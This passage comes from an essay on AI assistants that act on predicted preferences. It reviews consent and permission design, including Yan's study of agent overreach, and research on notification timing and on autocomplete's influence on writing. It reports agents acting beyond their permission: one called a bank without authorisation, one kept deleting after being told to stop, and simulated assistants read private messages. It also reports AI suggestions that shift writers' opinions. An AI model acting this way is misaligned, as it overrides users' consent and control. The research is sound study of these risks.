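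American rules have a similar emphasis. Vogel reports that California law now prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that consumer-protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill to create a federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to act like fiduciaries and put the user's interests first (CBS News, *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). A loyal agent would have less reason to infer permission the user hadn't given, but it could still act without permission in trying to help.

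Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, makes the most concrete proposal about permission. She wants it to be specific, so that letting an assistant read an inbox doesn't also let it send email, and she wants safeguards that users know about before it spends money or shares sensitive data. She also describes a recent dispute over agents working in people's online bank accounts. The banks objected to agents they hadn't vetted, and a White House adviser replied that customers had shared their data willingly. Both could be right, because a customer can let an agent into her account without agreeing to everything it does there. In one case an agent called a bank, without authorisation, to file a complaint.

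### The burden of choosing

Requiring specific permission gives people more decisions to make, and some would rather not make them. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, argues that choice can be a burden as well as a benefit. People have limited attention and often know that they lack information, so they may prefer to let an institution they trust pick their health or retirement plan. Sunstein thinks that insisting they choose anyway can itself be paternalistic. An assistant that asks a busy person for confirmation every time it turns on a light is open to the same criticism.

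Sunstein's test is to compare the burden of making decisions with the harm from errors. Buying soap is tedious and the wrong soap does little harm, so a default works well, especially one based on the buyer's past choices. Books are different, because people often enjoy choosing them and come across new subjects along the way. He counts learning and developing one's own preferences as reasons to keep choosing.

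He examined these ideas through "predictive shopping", in which a seller sends customers goods it predicts they will want, and charges them, without waiting for an order. He surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 500 Americans. Customers could return the goods for a refund or leave the programme.

| Goods | Would sign up | Would approve of enrolment without explicit consent |
|---|---|---|
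| Books from a favourite online shop | 41% | 29% |
| Household staples, reordered by a home monitor | 38% | 31% |

Most people rejected all four arrangements. Explicit consent seems to have mattered more for books than for staples. The 7-point gap for staples is small given the survey's margin of error of 4.5 points. In a smaller, informal survey of university students, 69% approved of automatic purchases of staples even without consent. These answers are more than ten years old and concern imaginary programmes, so they are weak evidence about what people would accept from Muse or Dots. But a seller that enrolled everyone in the staples programme would have charged a majority who said they wouldn't sign up.

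*Affording Choice*, a review of Sunstein's work in The New Rambler Review, finds him too cautious. Sunstein worries that a default based on past choices gives people more of what they already chose, and the reviewer replies that a sophisticated default could include some variety. Adding variety is a sensible fix for a traveller who always gets the same flight, but it doesn't show that she agreed to let anyone choose for her.

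Sunstein's argument is strongest as a defence of standing consent, where a person has chosen to delegate a decision and can take it back. But Sunstein also includes people who haven't delegated a decision but would if asked. An assistant that relied on this would be predicting a person's consent to its predictions, so it would do better to ask them once whether it may decide for them.

### Alexa's Hunches

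Amazon offers this kind of standing consent through Hunches, a feature of its voice assistant, Alexa. Hunches, which Amazon announced in 2018, looks for patterns in how people use their smart home devices. If someone turns off the kitchen light at ten every night but one night doesn't, Alexa can ask whether she wants it off.

*Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (Grossman, 2020) announced to device makers in December 2020 an option that lets Alexa act on its predictions without asking first. The option reached users the following month (*Alexa Hunches*, 2021). With it on, Alexa can turn off lights, change the thermostat or put a water heater into energy-saving mode when it predicts that people are away, and adjust some devices when it predicts that they are asleep. It learns from information such as when people speak to it and when they use their devices.

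Alexa's Hunches suggestions are on by default, but its automatic actions aren't, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*. Users have to set up the automatic actions and can then select types of device, such as lights or plugs (Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* gives the steps). A direct instruction also takes priority over a prediction in at least one case, since turning on a Honeywell Home thermostat's schedule disables Hunches for that thermostat.

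Turning off a lamp is among the most trivial and reversible things an assistant can do, but it can affect people other than the user. If the assistant wrongly guesses that nobody is home, it could leave a quiet guest in the dark. A user's consent could also grow to cover a device she hadn't thought about, because users can let Alexa act on groups of devices, and by default Alexa adds devices to groups automatically.

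Amazon estimates that features like Routines and Hunches help Alexa start more than 30% of smart-home interactions without the customer saying anything. Routines are rules that customers choose, so predictions account for only part of that figure.

### Do people's own rules protect them?

One simple rule is enough for an assistant that controls a lamp, but a person needs several for one that can also spend money, write to people and delete things. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people's own rules work. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of inbox tidying, travel to the airport and trip planning. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the participant had asked for. Yan counted the other 7, which went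 beyond the request, as overreach.

One group approved or denied every action. A second used a language model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third set four standing rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

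| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Time spent on permissions | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model reviews actions first | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants with standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who had to approve each action. They also saved about 13 seconds after Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, but that difference could have been due to chance. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

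The standing rules had so little effect because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

| Overreach action | Approved when reviewing everything | Approved after the model's review | Approved under own "ask" rule |
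|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "allow" or "never", which could explain part of the difference but can't explain all of it. Among all participants who wrote rules, 60% of the overreach actions went ahead, compared with 40% among those who approved everything.

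Recruitment was uneven because Yan assigned the last participants only to the standing-rules group to bring up its numbers. Among the 94 participants in the initial randomised sample, the gap was even larger, at 25 points, although only 16 of them had written rules. The study's lack of realism is a larger concern, because nobody stood to lose money, files or privacy, and people may be more careful with their own bank accounts.

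### Approval prompts as a safeguard

Strictly speaking, an act stops being overreach once the person knowingly approves it, but Yan measured whether actions went beyond the original request. Some of the approvals look sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, for example, which a helpful human would probably have offered to do. If all the approvals were like that, prompts would be working as intended by turning guesses into permission.

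Some approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day began, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle eight examples, such as reading private messages. Participants in the standing-rules group later saw 56 prompts for overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take on its own, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have tapped "Allow" without much thought. The study can't show which, and a company would have the same record of approval in either case.

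In this experiment, the people who saw the most prompts refused the most overreach, which doesn't fit the common explanation that poor approvals come from prompt fatigue. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that rate, a user who had to approve 100 actions a day would spend about 13 minutes on them, and she probably wouldn't still be reading carefully by the end. Fatigue is a reasonable worry over months of use, and it is why Meta lets Muse do lower-risk tasks without repeated approval.

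A prompt also protects a person poorly if she approves most of what she sees. The language model in Yan's second group referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Blocking everything it referred would have prevented all seven, but it would also have stopped three necessary actions, including the participant's ride to the airport. Participants who reviewed everything approved 2.8 of the seven overreach actions on average, so an assistant that attempted two unrequested actions a day and never asked would carry out fewer than one that attempted seven and asked about each.

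Participants reported a high sense of control in all three groups, so they couldn't have judged from their own impressions which design protected them best. Yan argues that "ask" only postpones the decision, so it isn't a neutral compromise between "allow" and "never". The clearest example is the rule for private information. Every action in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Ask" was still a reasonable choice, because they couldn't have known this in advance.

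Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, an assistant could propose a rule allowing messages to that person and ask the user to confirm it. The assistant would use her past behaviour to decide what to propose, and her confirmation would give it permission. Nobody in the study tried such rules, so we don't know whether they would reduce unwanted approvals.

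A firm "never" rule also depends on software recognising which tools the rule covers. Yan built a separate prototype in which a language model sorted an agent's tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. An instruction in plain language can fail more completely. Yan cites Summer Yue, who had told her agent to "confirm before acting", but it kept deleting even when she told it to stop.

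For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. This would avoid many prompts, but it treats silence as consent, which is not allowed under European law for cookies and extra charges. The countdown is harmless for controlling a lamp, and defensible for a purchase if the user agreed to it beforehand. If a traveller is asleep and never agreed to it, a sixty-second countdown is the same as booking without asking.

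## Predicting when to interrupt: evidence from notifications

An assistant that asks before it books still has to choose when to ask. Most evidence on timing comes from phone notifications, because app makers send so many that they can test different timings on hundreds of thousands of people.

*Intelligent Notification Systems* (Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2017) reviews studies of how interruptions affect people. People take longer and make more mistakes on complex computer tasks when interrupted, and they mind less when the interruption relates to what they are doing. But they say they would rather put up with some disruption than miss something important.

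### How a phone predicts a good moment

Katevas, Leontiadis and colleagues (2017) built a fairly typical system in *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches*. They logged 446,268 notifications on the phones of 279 people over five weeks. For each notification, they computed 145 facts about the recipient and her recent phone use, such as how often she had unlocked her phone in the past hour, what kind of app she had last opened, and whether she was at home or at work. They trained the system to predict whether, within ten minutes, she would open the app that sent the notification.

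The system learns to predict whether the person opens the app, and this outcome is called the label. Nobody can directly observe whether a moment was good, so researchers have to choose an observable substitute, and their choice determines what counts as a success. If the traveller reads "Your flight is cancelled" on her lock screen and immediately phones the airline without opening the app, the system records a failure. It records a success even if she was about to open the app anyway.

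For people who weren't in its training data, the system had an AUC of about 0.7. This means that, given one notification that was opened promptly and one that wasn't, it rated the promptly opened one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At one setting, it identified half of the notifications that people opened promptly and correctly rejected 80% of the rest.

How useful that is depends on the type of app. People opened the app within ten minutes of 59% of notifications from messaging apps, but only 17.5% of those from email. If the system were equally accurate for both, people would have promptly opened 78% of the messages it picked and 35% of the emails.

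The system then has to decide whether to send the notification, drop it or wait. It can do this by comparing the predicted probability with a threshold. Horvitz's rule is one way to set that threshold. The wait is often short. Mehrotra and Musolesi cite a study of 42 people whose spells of inattention to their phones typically lasted two to five minutes.

According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook first decides whether to show a notification inside the app, where the person will find it on her next visit, and then separately decides whether to push it to her phone. It predicts, among other things, whether she will tap the notification and whether it will make her turn notifications off. The inputs include how many notifications of the same type she has tapped before and how long ago she last used Facebook.

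### Early accuracy figures

Mehrotra and Musolesi list results from several early phone studies.

| What the system predicted | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the person would say it was a good moment | 20 | 60% |
| Whether she would attend to a message quickly | 24 | 70.6% |
| Whether she was attentive to notifications | 42 | 80% |
| Whether she was available for a phone call | 418 | 83.2% |

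The systems were predicting different things, so these figures don't show that some were better than others. As with patients' treatment choices, accuracy also means little unless you know how often a simple guess would be right. Still, the lowest figure comes from the study that asked people for their own view of the moment, while the others relied on behaviour, which may be easier to predict.

Timing may also matter less than content. In one study that Mehrotra and Musolesi describe, 11 people said which topics interested them and when they would like to hear about them. Each day they received three notifications on interesting topics and three on dull ones, and half of the six arrived at times they had chosen. People were much more receptive to the interesting topics, but timing made no significant difference. With only 11 participants, the study could easily have missed an effect of timing.

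Mehrotra and his colleagues also tried something close to Yan's proposal that an assistant should suggest permission rules for the user to confirm. Their software, PrefMiner, looked for patterns in how people had responded to notifications and suggested rules for filtering out unwanted ones. People accepted 57% of its 179 suggestions. The rest were also based on their past behaviour, but they didn't want their phones to apply those rules.

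### The Yahoo! JAPAN trial

In September 2016, Yahoo! JAPAN tested the timing of news alerts in its Android app with more than 680,000 users over three weeks (Okoshi, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2017, *Attention and Engagement-Awareness in the Wild*). For about half of them, the app held back alerts until it detected a breakpoint, a moment when the person seemed to be moving from one activity to another. The others received alerts immediately.

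*People's Interruptibility in-the-wild* (Tsubouchi and Okoshi, 2017) describes the model, which used 387 features, including the hour, the ringer volume, the network connection and whether the person was walking or still, as well as changes in any of these. A breakpoint counted as a success if the person tapped the notification within ten seconds. Every night Yahoo! JAPAN retrained the model on all the data it had collected and sent the new version to users' phones. One of the features that gained the most weight during the trial was the phone being tilted after lying still, so the model seems to have learned, in part, to detect when someone picks up their phone.

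Katevas and colleagues report that the average response time fell from 54 minutes to 27. Although the app delayed alerts by about four minutes on average, people still got to them much sooner than they would have without the delay.

It is less clear whether people also opened more of them. Okoshi and colleagues say they did, but Katevas and colleagues, describing the same trial, say the increases in clicks and engagement were not statistically significant. A redesigned version did better in a 28-day test on 382,518 users, raising the click rate by up to 60.7% (Okoshi, Tsubouchi and Tokuda, 2019, *Real-World Product Deployment of Adaptive Push Notification Scheduling on Smartphones*). Yahoo! JAPAN then turned it on for everyone.

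A faster response doesn't show that the person was glad of the interruption. A notification that nobody opens has no response time, so average response times leave out people who found an alert annoying and ignored it. Someone who has just picked up her phone to call her mother can respond to a news alert within seconds and then forget the call. Mehrotra and Musolesi also cite research in which people responded faster when they were stressed, and faster to personal messages when they felt social pressure to reply. A system that learned only from response speed might therefore interrupt people more often when they are stressed.

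Better evidence that notifying people at breakpoints helps them comes from much smaller studies in which Okoshi's team asked participants about their mental workload. In a controlled study of 37 people, notifications at breakpoints reduced workload by 46% for those most sensitive to interruption, compared with notifications at random times. In everyday use by 30 people, the reduction was 33%.

But clever timing doesn't always help. *The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications* describes a trial of a stress-management app in which 77 people received notifications timed by phone sensors, daily notifications within set hours, or occasional ones. People saw and acted on more notifications when they received them more often, but sensor-based timing made no meaningful difference.

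### Predicting a click and estimating an effect

A notification that someone is likely to tap may still not change what they do. Meta (2022) found this with Instagram's daily digest, which tells people that their friends have posted new stories. The company used a model to predict who would tap the digest and stopped sending it to people who probably wouldn't. The click rate rose, but many of the digests went to people who used Instagram heavily and would have seen the stories anyway.

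Suppose that one person opens Instagram nearly every day and another opens it about once a week.

| | Daily user | Weekly user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tapping the digest | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of using Instagram that day with the digest | 96% | 30% |
| Chance of using Instagram that day without it | 95% | 15% |
| Difference the digest makes | 1 point | 15 points |

With a click model, the digest would go to the daily user, since she is three times as likely to tap. But sending 100 digests to people like her would produce 60 taps and only one extra person using the app. Sending them to people like the weekly user would produce 20 taps and 15 extra people using the app.

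Meta therefore tried to estimate the last row directly. For user *i* the effect of a digest is

*u*ᵢ = P(active | do(send)) − P(active | do(drop))

where "do" means that the system itself makes the choice. The company couldn't estimate this by comparing people who had received digests with people who hadn't, because the click model had sent more digests to active users. It also couldn't observe what the same person would have done both with and without the same digest. So it ran an experiment that dropped half of the eligible digests at random, and trained a neural network on the results to estimate the effect for different kinds of people.

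Instagram then sends a digest only if its estimated effect is high enough. Because the estimates drift over time, the system converts each one into a rank between 0 and 1 and sends the digests ranked above 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of digests to send. If *r* is 0.3, it sends the 30% with the largest estimated effects. Meta says that this method sent substantially fewer digests than the click model, without reducing engagement.

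This is an improvement, but it measures only the effect on Instagram use, and the largest effects may be on people who don't want to use it more. The weekly user might have decided to spend less time on her phone. When Pinterest optimised for activity in this way, it cut its total volume of notifications by 6% to 24%, according to *Push Notifications*, an overview of industry methods. Its most active users received fewer emails, while people who had visited on only one to three of the past 28 days received more.

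An assistant would have to estimate how a notification would affect something the person cares about. It could be almost certain that the traveller would tap a message saying her flight was cancelled. But the message would change nothing if the airline had already phoned to tell her.

The causal method hasn't replaced click prediction at Instagram. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) says that the app's models still aim for measures such as clicks and time spent, and concedes that this can make notifications repetitive enough for people to turn them off. Meta's remedy is to lower the score of any notification that resembles a recent one:

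Score = *R* × (1 − *w*₁*p*₁) × (1 − *w*₂*p*₂) × …

Here *R* is the original score, each *p* is 1 if the notification matches a recent one in some respect, such as its author, and 0 otherwise, and each *w* is the size of the penalty. A notification that scores 0.8 but repeats both the author (*w* = 0.3) and the type of content (*w* = 0.2) falls to about 0.45, below one that scores 0.5 and repeats neither. The company reports fewer notifications and a higher click rate. People may have liked the variety, but dropping the notifications they were least likely to tap would also raise the click rate.

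### Effects that change over time

Facebook ran a year-long test in which some users received only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. A notification could count as relevant if a model predicted that the person would rate it five out of five in a survey, so the system was predicting a stated preference instead of a click. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes a blog post in which Meta's data scientists described the result. At first, people who received fewer notifications used Facebook less. Their usage recovered over the following months, and by the end of the year they were using it more.

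Meta has an interest in this result, because it earns more when people use Facebook more, and it looks good if users' satisfaction and its own revenue go together. The account is also Meta's own description of an internal test. But the company had no reason to invent the short-term loss, and the data scientists presented the result as a warning to other companies about stopping tests too early. Higher usage doesn't show that people were better off. As Kleinberg and colleagues explain, people can spend longer on something and get less out of it.

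Other test results have also reversed over time. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) say in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that companies typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. They describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait, from certain users' feeds. Those users were more active on most metrics after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and begun to rise.

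Prompts can lose their effect, as happened with HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk more. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* describes its first version, which combined an activity-tracking wristband with a phone app that suggested short walks or breaks from sitting. Its developers tested the suggestions in a six-week "micro-randomised" trial. In this kind of trial, researchers repeatedly randomise whether each person gets a prompt, instead of assigning her to one group for the whole trial. They can then compare moments with and without a prompt, and see whether the difference changes from week to week.

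Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*. Each of the 44 participants could receive up to five suggestions a day. On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the about 253 people would otherwise have taken in the next half hour, an increase of 14% that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). At the start of the trial a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66%, but the effect faded over the six weeks.

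A trial that lasted only a few days would have made the suggestions look much more effective than they were. The effect may have declined because people grew used to the prompts, ran out of convenient walks or lost interest in the study. Whatever the reason, an assistant that learned in its first week that a person responds well to reminders could keep sending them long after they stopped working.

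### Batches and silence

One alternative to predicting a good moment is to deliver notifications at fixed times. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues) tested this on 237 smartphone owners in India. After a normal week, an app delivered each person's notifications in one of four ways for two weeks: as usual, every hour, three times a day (9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. People could still open any app to check for messages.

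The table gives the difference from people who received notifications as usual, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium-sized effect.

| Outcome | Three batches a day | Hourly batches | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Feeling productive | +0.58 | +0.18 | +0.23 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.19 | +0.56 |
| Fear of missing out | +0.43 | +0.32 | +0.60 |

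Delivering notifications in three batches a day made people less stressed and more attentive, and they unlocked their phones about a third less often, but they worried more about missing something. People who got no notifications shared that worry and were also more anxious, and their attention didn't improve. Hourly batches changed little except how interrupted people felt.

The study measured many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Fitz and colleagues also excluded 108 people who didn't complete enough surveys, although dropout was similar in the treatment and control groups. When asked several weeks later, participants hadn't noticed the benefits that appeared in their daily answers. If people can't tell which schedule suits them, an assistant may learn little by asking them afterwards how well its timing worked.

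A later preregistered experiment, *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), also found drawbacks to turning notifications off. Disabling them for a week didn't change how often the 205 participants checked their phones or how long they used them, and had no effect on productivity or distraction. It made them more afraid of missing out, though they also felt that their checking was less habitual.

So an assistant could save routine suggestions and deliver them at two or three fixed times a day, without predicting anything about the person's attention. Urgent messages would still need an exception, because the last seat might sell at 6 a.m., before the traveller gets the 9 a.m. batch.

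### Interruptions from coding assistants

An AI coding assistant has more information than a phone about when to interrupt, because it has access to the work it would be interrupting. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) had 18 programmers try an assistant that waited for requests and two versions that offered help unprompted. The programmers worked more efficiently with the proactive versions, but the offers also disrupted their work. The disruption was milder when the assistant showed where it was working and what it was doing.

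Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied timing more directly in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*. For five days, 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered unprompted improvements to their code, and the researchers analysed 229 of these offers. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers that came at natural boundaries in their work, such as just after committing a set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as just after they had rejected an edit.

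Developers also took an average of 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed offer, compared with 101 seconds for a suggestion they had requested. Good timing may not explain this difference, because developers may have asked for help with harder problems. The moments also weren't random, and someone who has just rejected an edit may be annoyed with the assistant whatever it offers next. Still, the pattern fits the phone studies, where interruptions also worked better between activities than during them.

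### Preparing without interrupting

An assistant can avoid many of these timing problems by working on its guess silently until the person needs the result. ProAct, a system Hu, Lyu and colleagues describe in *Anticipate and Learn* (2026), does this between a user's messages. If a user schedules a project review for the next morning, ProAct might predict that she will want slides, a summary of risks or an agenda. It scores each predicted need for relevance, timeliness, how much it doesn't yet know and how much further work would help. In the paper's example, the slides score 95, 95, 80 and 90 out of 100, for an average of 90. ProAct gathers material for any need that scores at least 60.

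ProAct can then push what it has prepared to the user immediately, queue it for a later reply, or store it silently in memory. A wrong guess stored in memory wastes only computing time, so ProAct can prepare for needs that are too uncertain to mention. Pushing a wrong guess interrupts the user as much as any other notification would.

Hu and colleagues tested ProAct with simulated users in 200 scenarios.

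| | Waits for requests | Prepares without predicting needs | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until all essential needs were met | 8.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Questions the user had to ask | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Claims with no support in the facts | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Extra tokens used per scenario | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and their number roughly measures how much computing a system uses. The middle column shows that background work hardly helped unless the system had predicted what the user would need. ProAct anticipated about 43% of the predictable needs, and each user had to ask roughly one fewer question. When the researchers let it do more searches on a smaller set of scenarios, it anticipated more needs, but the number of questions didn't keep falling.

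These results probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that some needs followed predictably from earlier ones, and another language model judged whether ProAct had met them. Real people change the subject more often. Hu and colleagues also warn that prepared material can interfere with answering the user's actual question well. But preparing doesn't have to succeed often to be worthwhile if it takes little computing and users don't see the mistakes.

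## How text suggestions change what people write and think

Autocomplete is probably the most widely used system that acts on a predicted preference, in this case a guess about what someone means to say. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) cites a survey in which 44% of Americans said they used predictive text at least somewhat often. Autocomplete shows the user its guesses whenever she pauses, whereas an assistant's wrong guesses rarely bother anyone when it prepares material in the background.

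Experiments have found that text suggestions change what people write, sometimes even when the writer rejects them, and that slanted suggestions can change the opinions people report afterwards. The size of these effects in everyday use is much less clear.

### Suggestions that arrive before the thought

Suppose the traveller emails the airline about her cancelled flight. She types "I would like" and stops, because she hasn't decided whether to ask for a refund or a later flight. A second later, her email program suggests "a full refund" in grey text. She can press Tab to accept it or carry on typing.

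Autocomplete systems wait for pauses because a suggestion is little use to someone who is typing quickly. In the experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), the software requested a continuation from a language model after the writer had stopped for three-quarters of a second, and the text appeared about 1.5 seconds into the pause. The software cannot distinguish a writer who is searching for a word from one who is still working out what she thinks, because both pause. A suggestion saves the first writer some typing, but it may supply the second writer's idea.

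*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens during these pauses. The researchers asked 19 people to write a short post about social media's effect on society, using an assistant that favoured one side. Each participant then watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking at each point.

Many participants said the suggestions interrupted them while they were still forming a thought. One recalled, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Participants found it easier to judge a finished sentence than to write one, so they often considered whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought.

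People agree with many things they would never have thought to say, so they can accept a suggestion that they wouldn't have come up with themselves. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another said that misinformation and hate speech wouldn't have come to mind without the suggestions. Even rejected suggestions could influence the post, because some participants went on to argue against them.

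Participants still felt in control because they could delete or edit anything. One noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position but didn't mind, because they could always take the words back. But participants couldn't see the ideas the assistant hadn't offered, or know which ideas they would have had without it. Being able to reject suggestions therefore protects people less than it seems to, as with approval prompts.

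Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions, 829 of which included suggestions. The logs came from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence, but they show how the process worked on a larger scale. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one. Reading and judging suggestions seems to have used up most of the time they saved by typing less.

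If a participant saw at least one suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were 3.97 times as high. This would raise a 20% chance of appearing to about 50%. When the researchers counted only text that participants typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 20% chance to about 29%.

These ratios probably overstate the influence of the suggestions, because the model based each suggestion on what the person had already written. Someone who began a sentence about loneliness would see more suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People whose assistant was critical of social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while those with a favourable assistant wrote more about global connections. Both groups also covered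 a narrower range of topics.

### More predictable and more alike

Autocomplete can change people's writing even when nobody has designed it to promote an opinion. A language model suggests words that are likely to come next, so people who accept its suggestions will tend to write more predictably. *Predictive text encourages predictable writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) reported this effect in image captions. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. Arnold's dissertation (2020) reported that suggesting whole phrases made writing even more predictable than suggesting single words, and that phrases with a positive slant led people to write more positively.

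If many people use the same model, their writing may also become more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which had no instructions to favour either culture.

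The model's first food suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. None of these participants wrote about the first public figure it suggested. They often ignored such suggestions, but about 53% of their finished text came from the model, compared with 42% for Americans.

The researchers measured how similar the Indian and American essays were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The suggestions moved Indian writing towards the way Americans wrote unaided more than they moved American writing towards Indian styles. They also made it harder for a simple statistical model to identify an author's country:

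| Essays | Country identified correctly without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Email to the boss only | 82.9% | 60% |

Always guessing "India" would have been right for about 55% of the people who had suggestions, so the model could hardly distinguish the Indian writers' emails from the others. An email about leave contains few obvious clues, such as the name of a dish or festival, so the suggestions seem to have changed people's style as well as their choice of subject. Essays about Diwali also lost detail. People writing without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while people with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

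The study had only 118 participants, which matters more than is apparent from the paper's statistics. The similarity scores come from thousands of pairs of essays, but the same people wrote all of them, so the pairs are not independent. There is also little evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose. Among Indian participants, three essays written with suggestions named sushi as a favourite food and none written without them did, but the share who wrote about Christmas was similar with suggestions (14%) and without (12.5%).

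People resist some suggestions more than others. Baumler and Daumé had 414 people write short stories, some with single-word suggestions that either followed or contradicted gender stereotypes. Writers overrode the system much more often when it kept suggesting that a president was a woman, for instance, than when it suggested a man. In some scenarios, suggestions that contradicted stereotypes led to more stories that did the same, but such stories never outnumbered the stereotypical ones. Single words may be easier to ignore than phrases, and these writers had strong expectations. Someone with only a vague idea of what to say might be easier to steer.

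### Accepting text that says something else

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that accepting a suggestion, which appears to reveal a preference, shows what the writer meant. The researchers studied whole paragraphs instead of autocomplete. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version of each, using the writer's rating of the proposal, a list of reasons or the complete paragraph. It had no instructions to change the writer's position, and the writers could edit its version until it reflected their opinion.

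Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said that it reflected their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which version they had received rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The increase in perceived confidence was largest for people whose own writing sounded unsure, at about 18 points, compared with less than 3 points for people who already sounded sure of themselves, so the differences between writers shrank.

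The writers didn't want all of these changes. When the researchers asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their political views seem more extreme, the writers' average rating was 35 out of 100. Many therefore approved text with an effect they said they disliked, perhaps because they didn't notice it or thought clearer writing was worth it. In a second experiment, warning people that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't lead them to edit more or to prefer their own version more often.

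The researchers also tried generating several paragraphs and choosing the one they predicted would best preserve the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's version to their own in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. Writers had liked text that sounded confident and clear, and the more faithful paragraphs sounded less so. A company that chose its writing model by how often people accepted the model's text would have picked the one that misrepresented them more.

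### Can suggestions change opinions?

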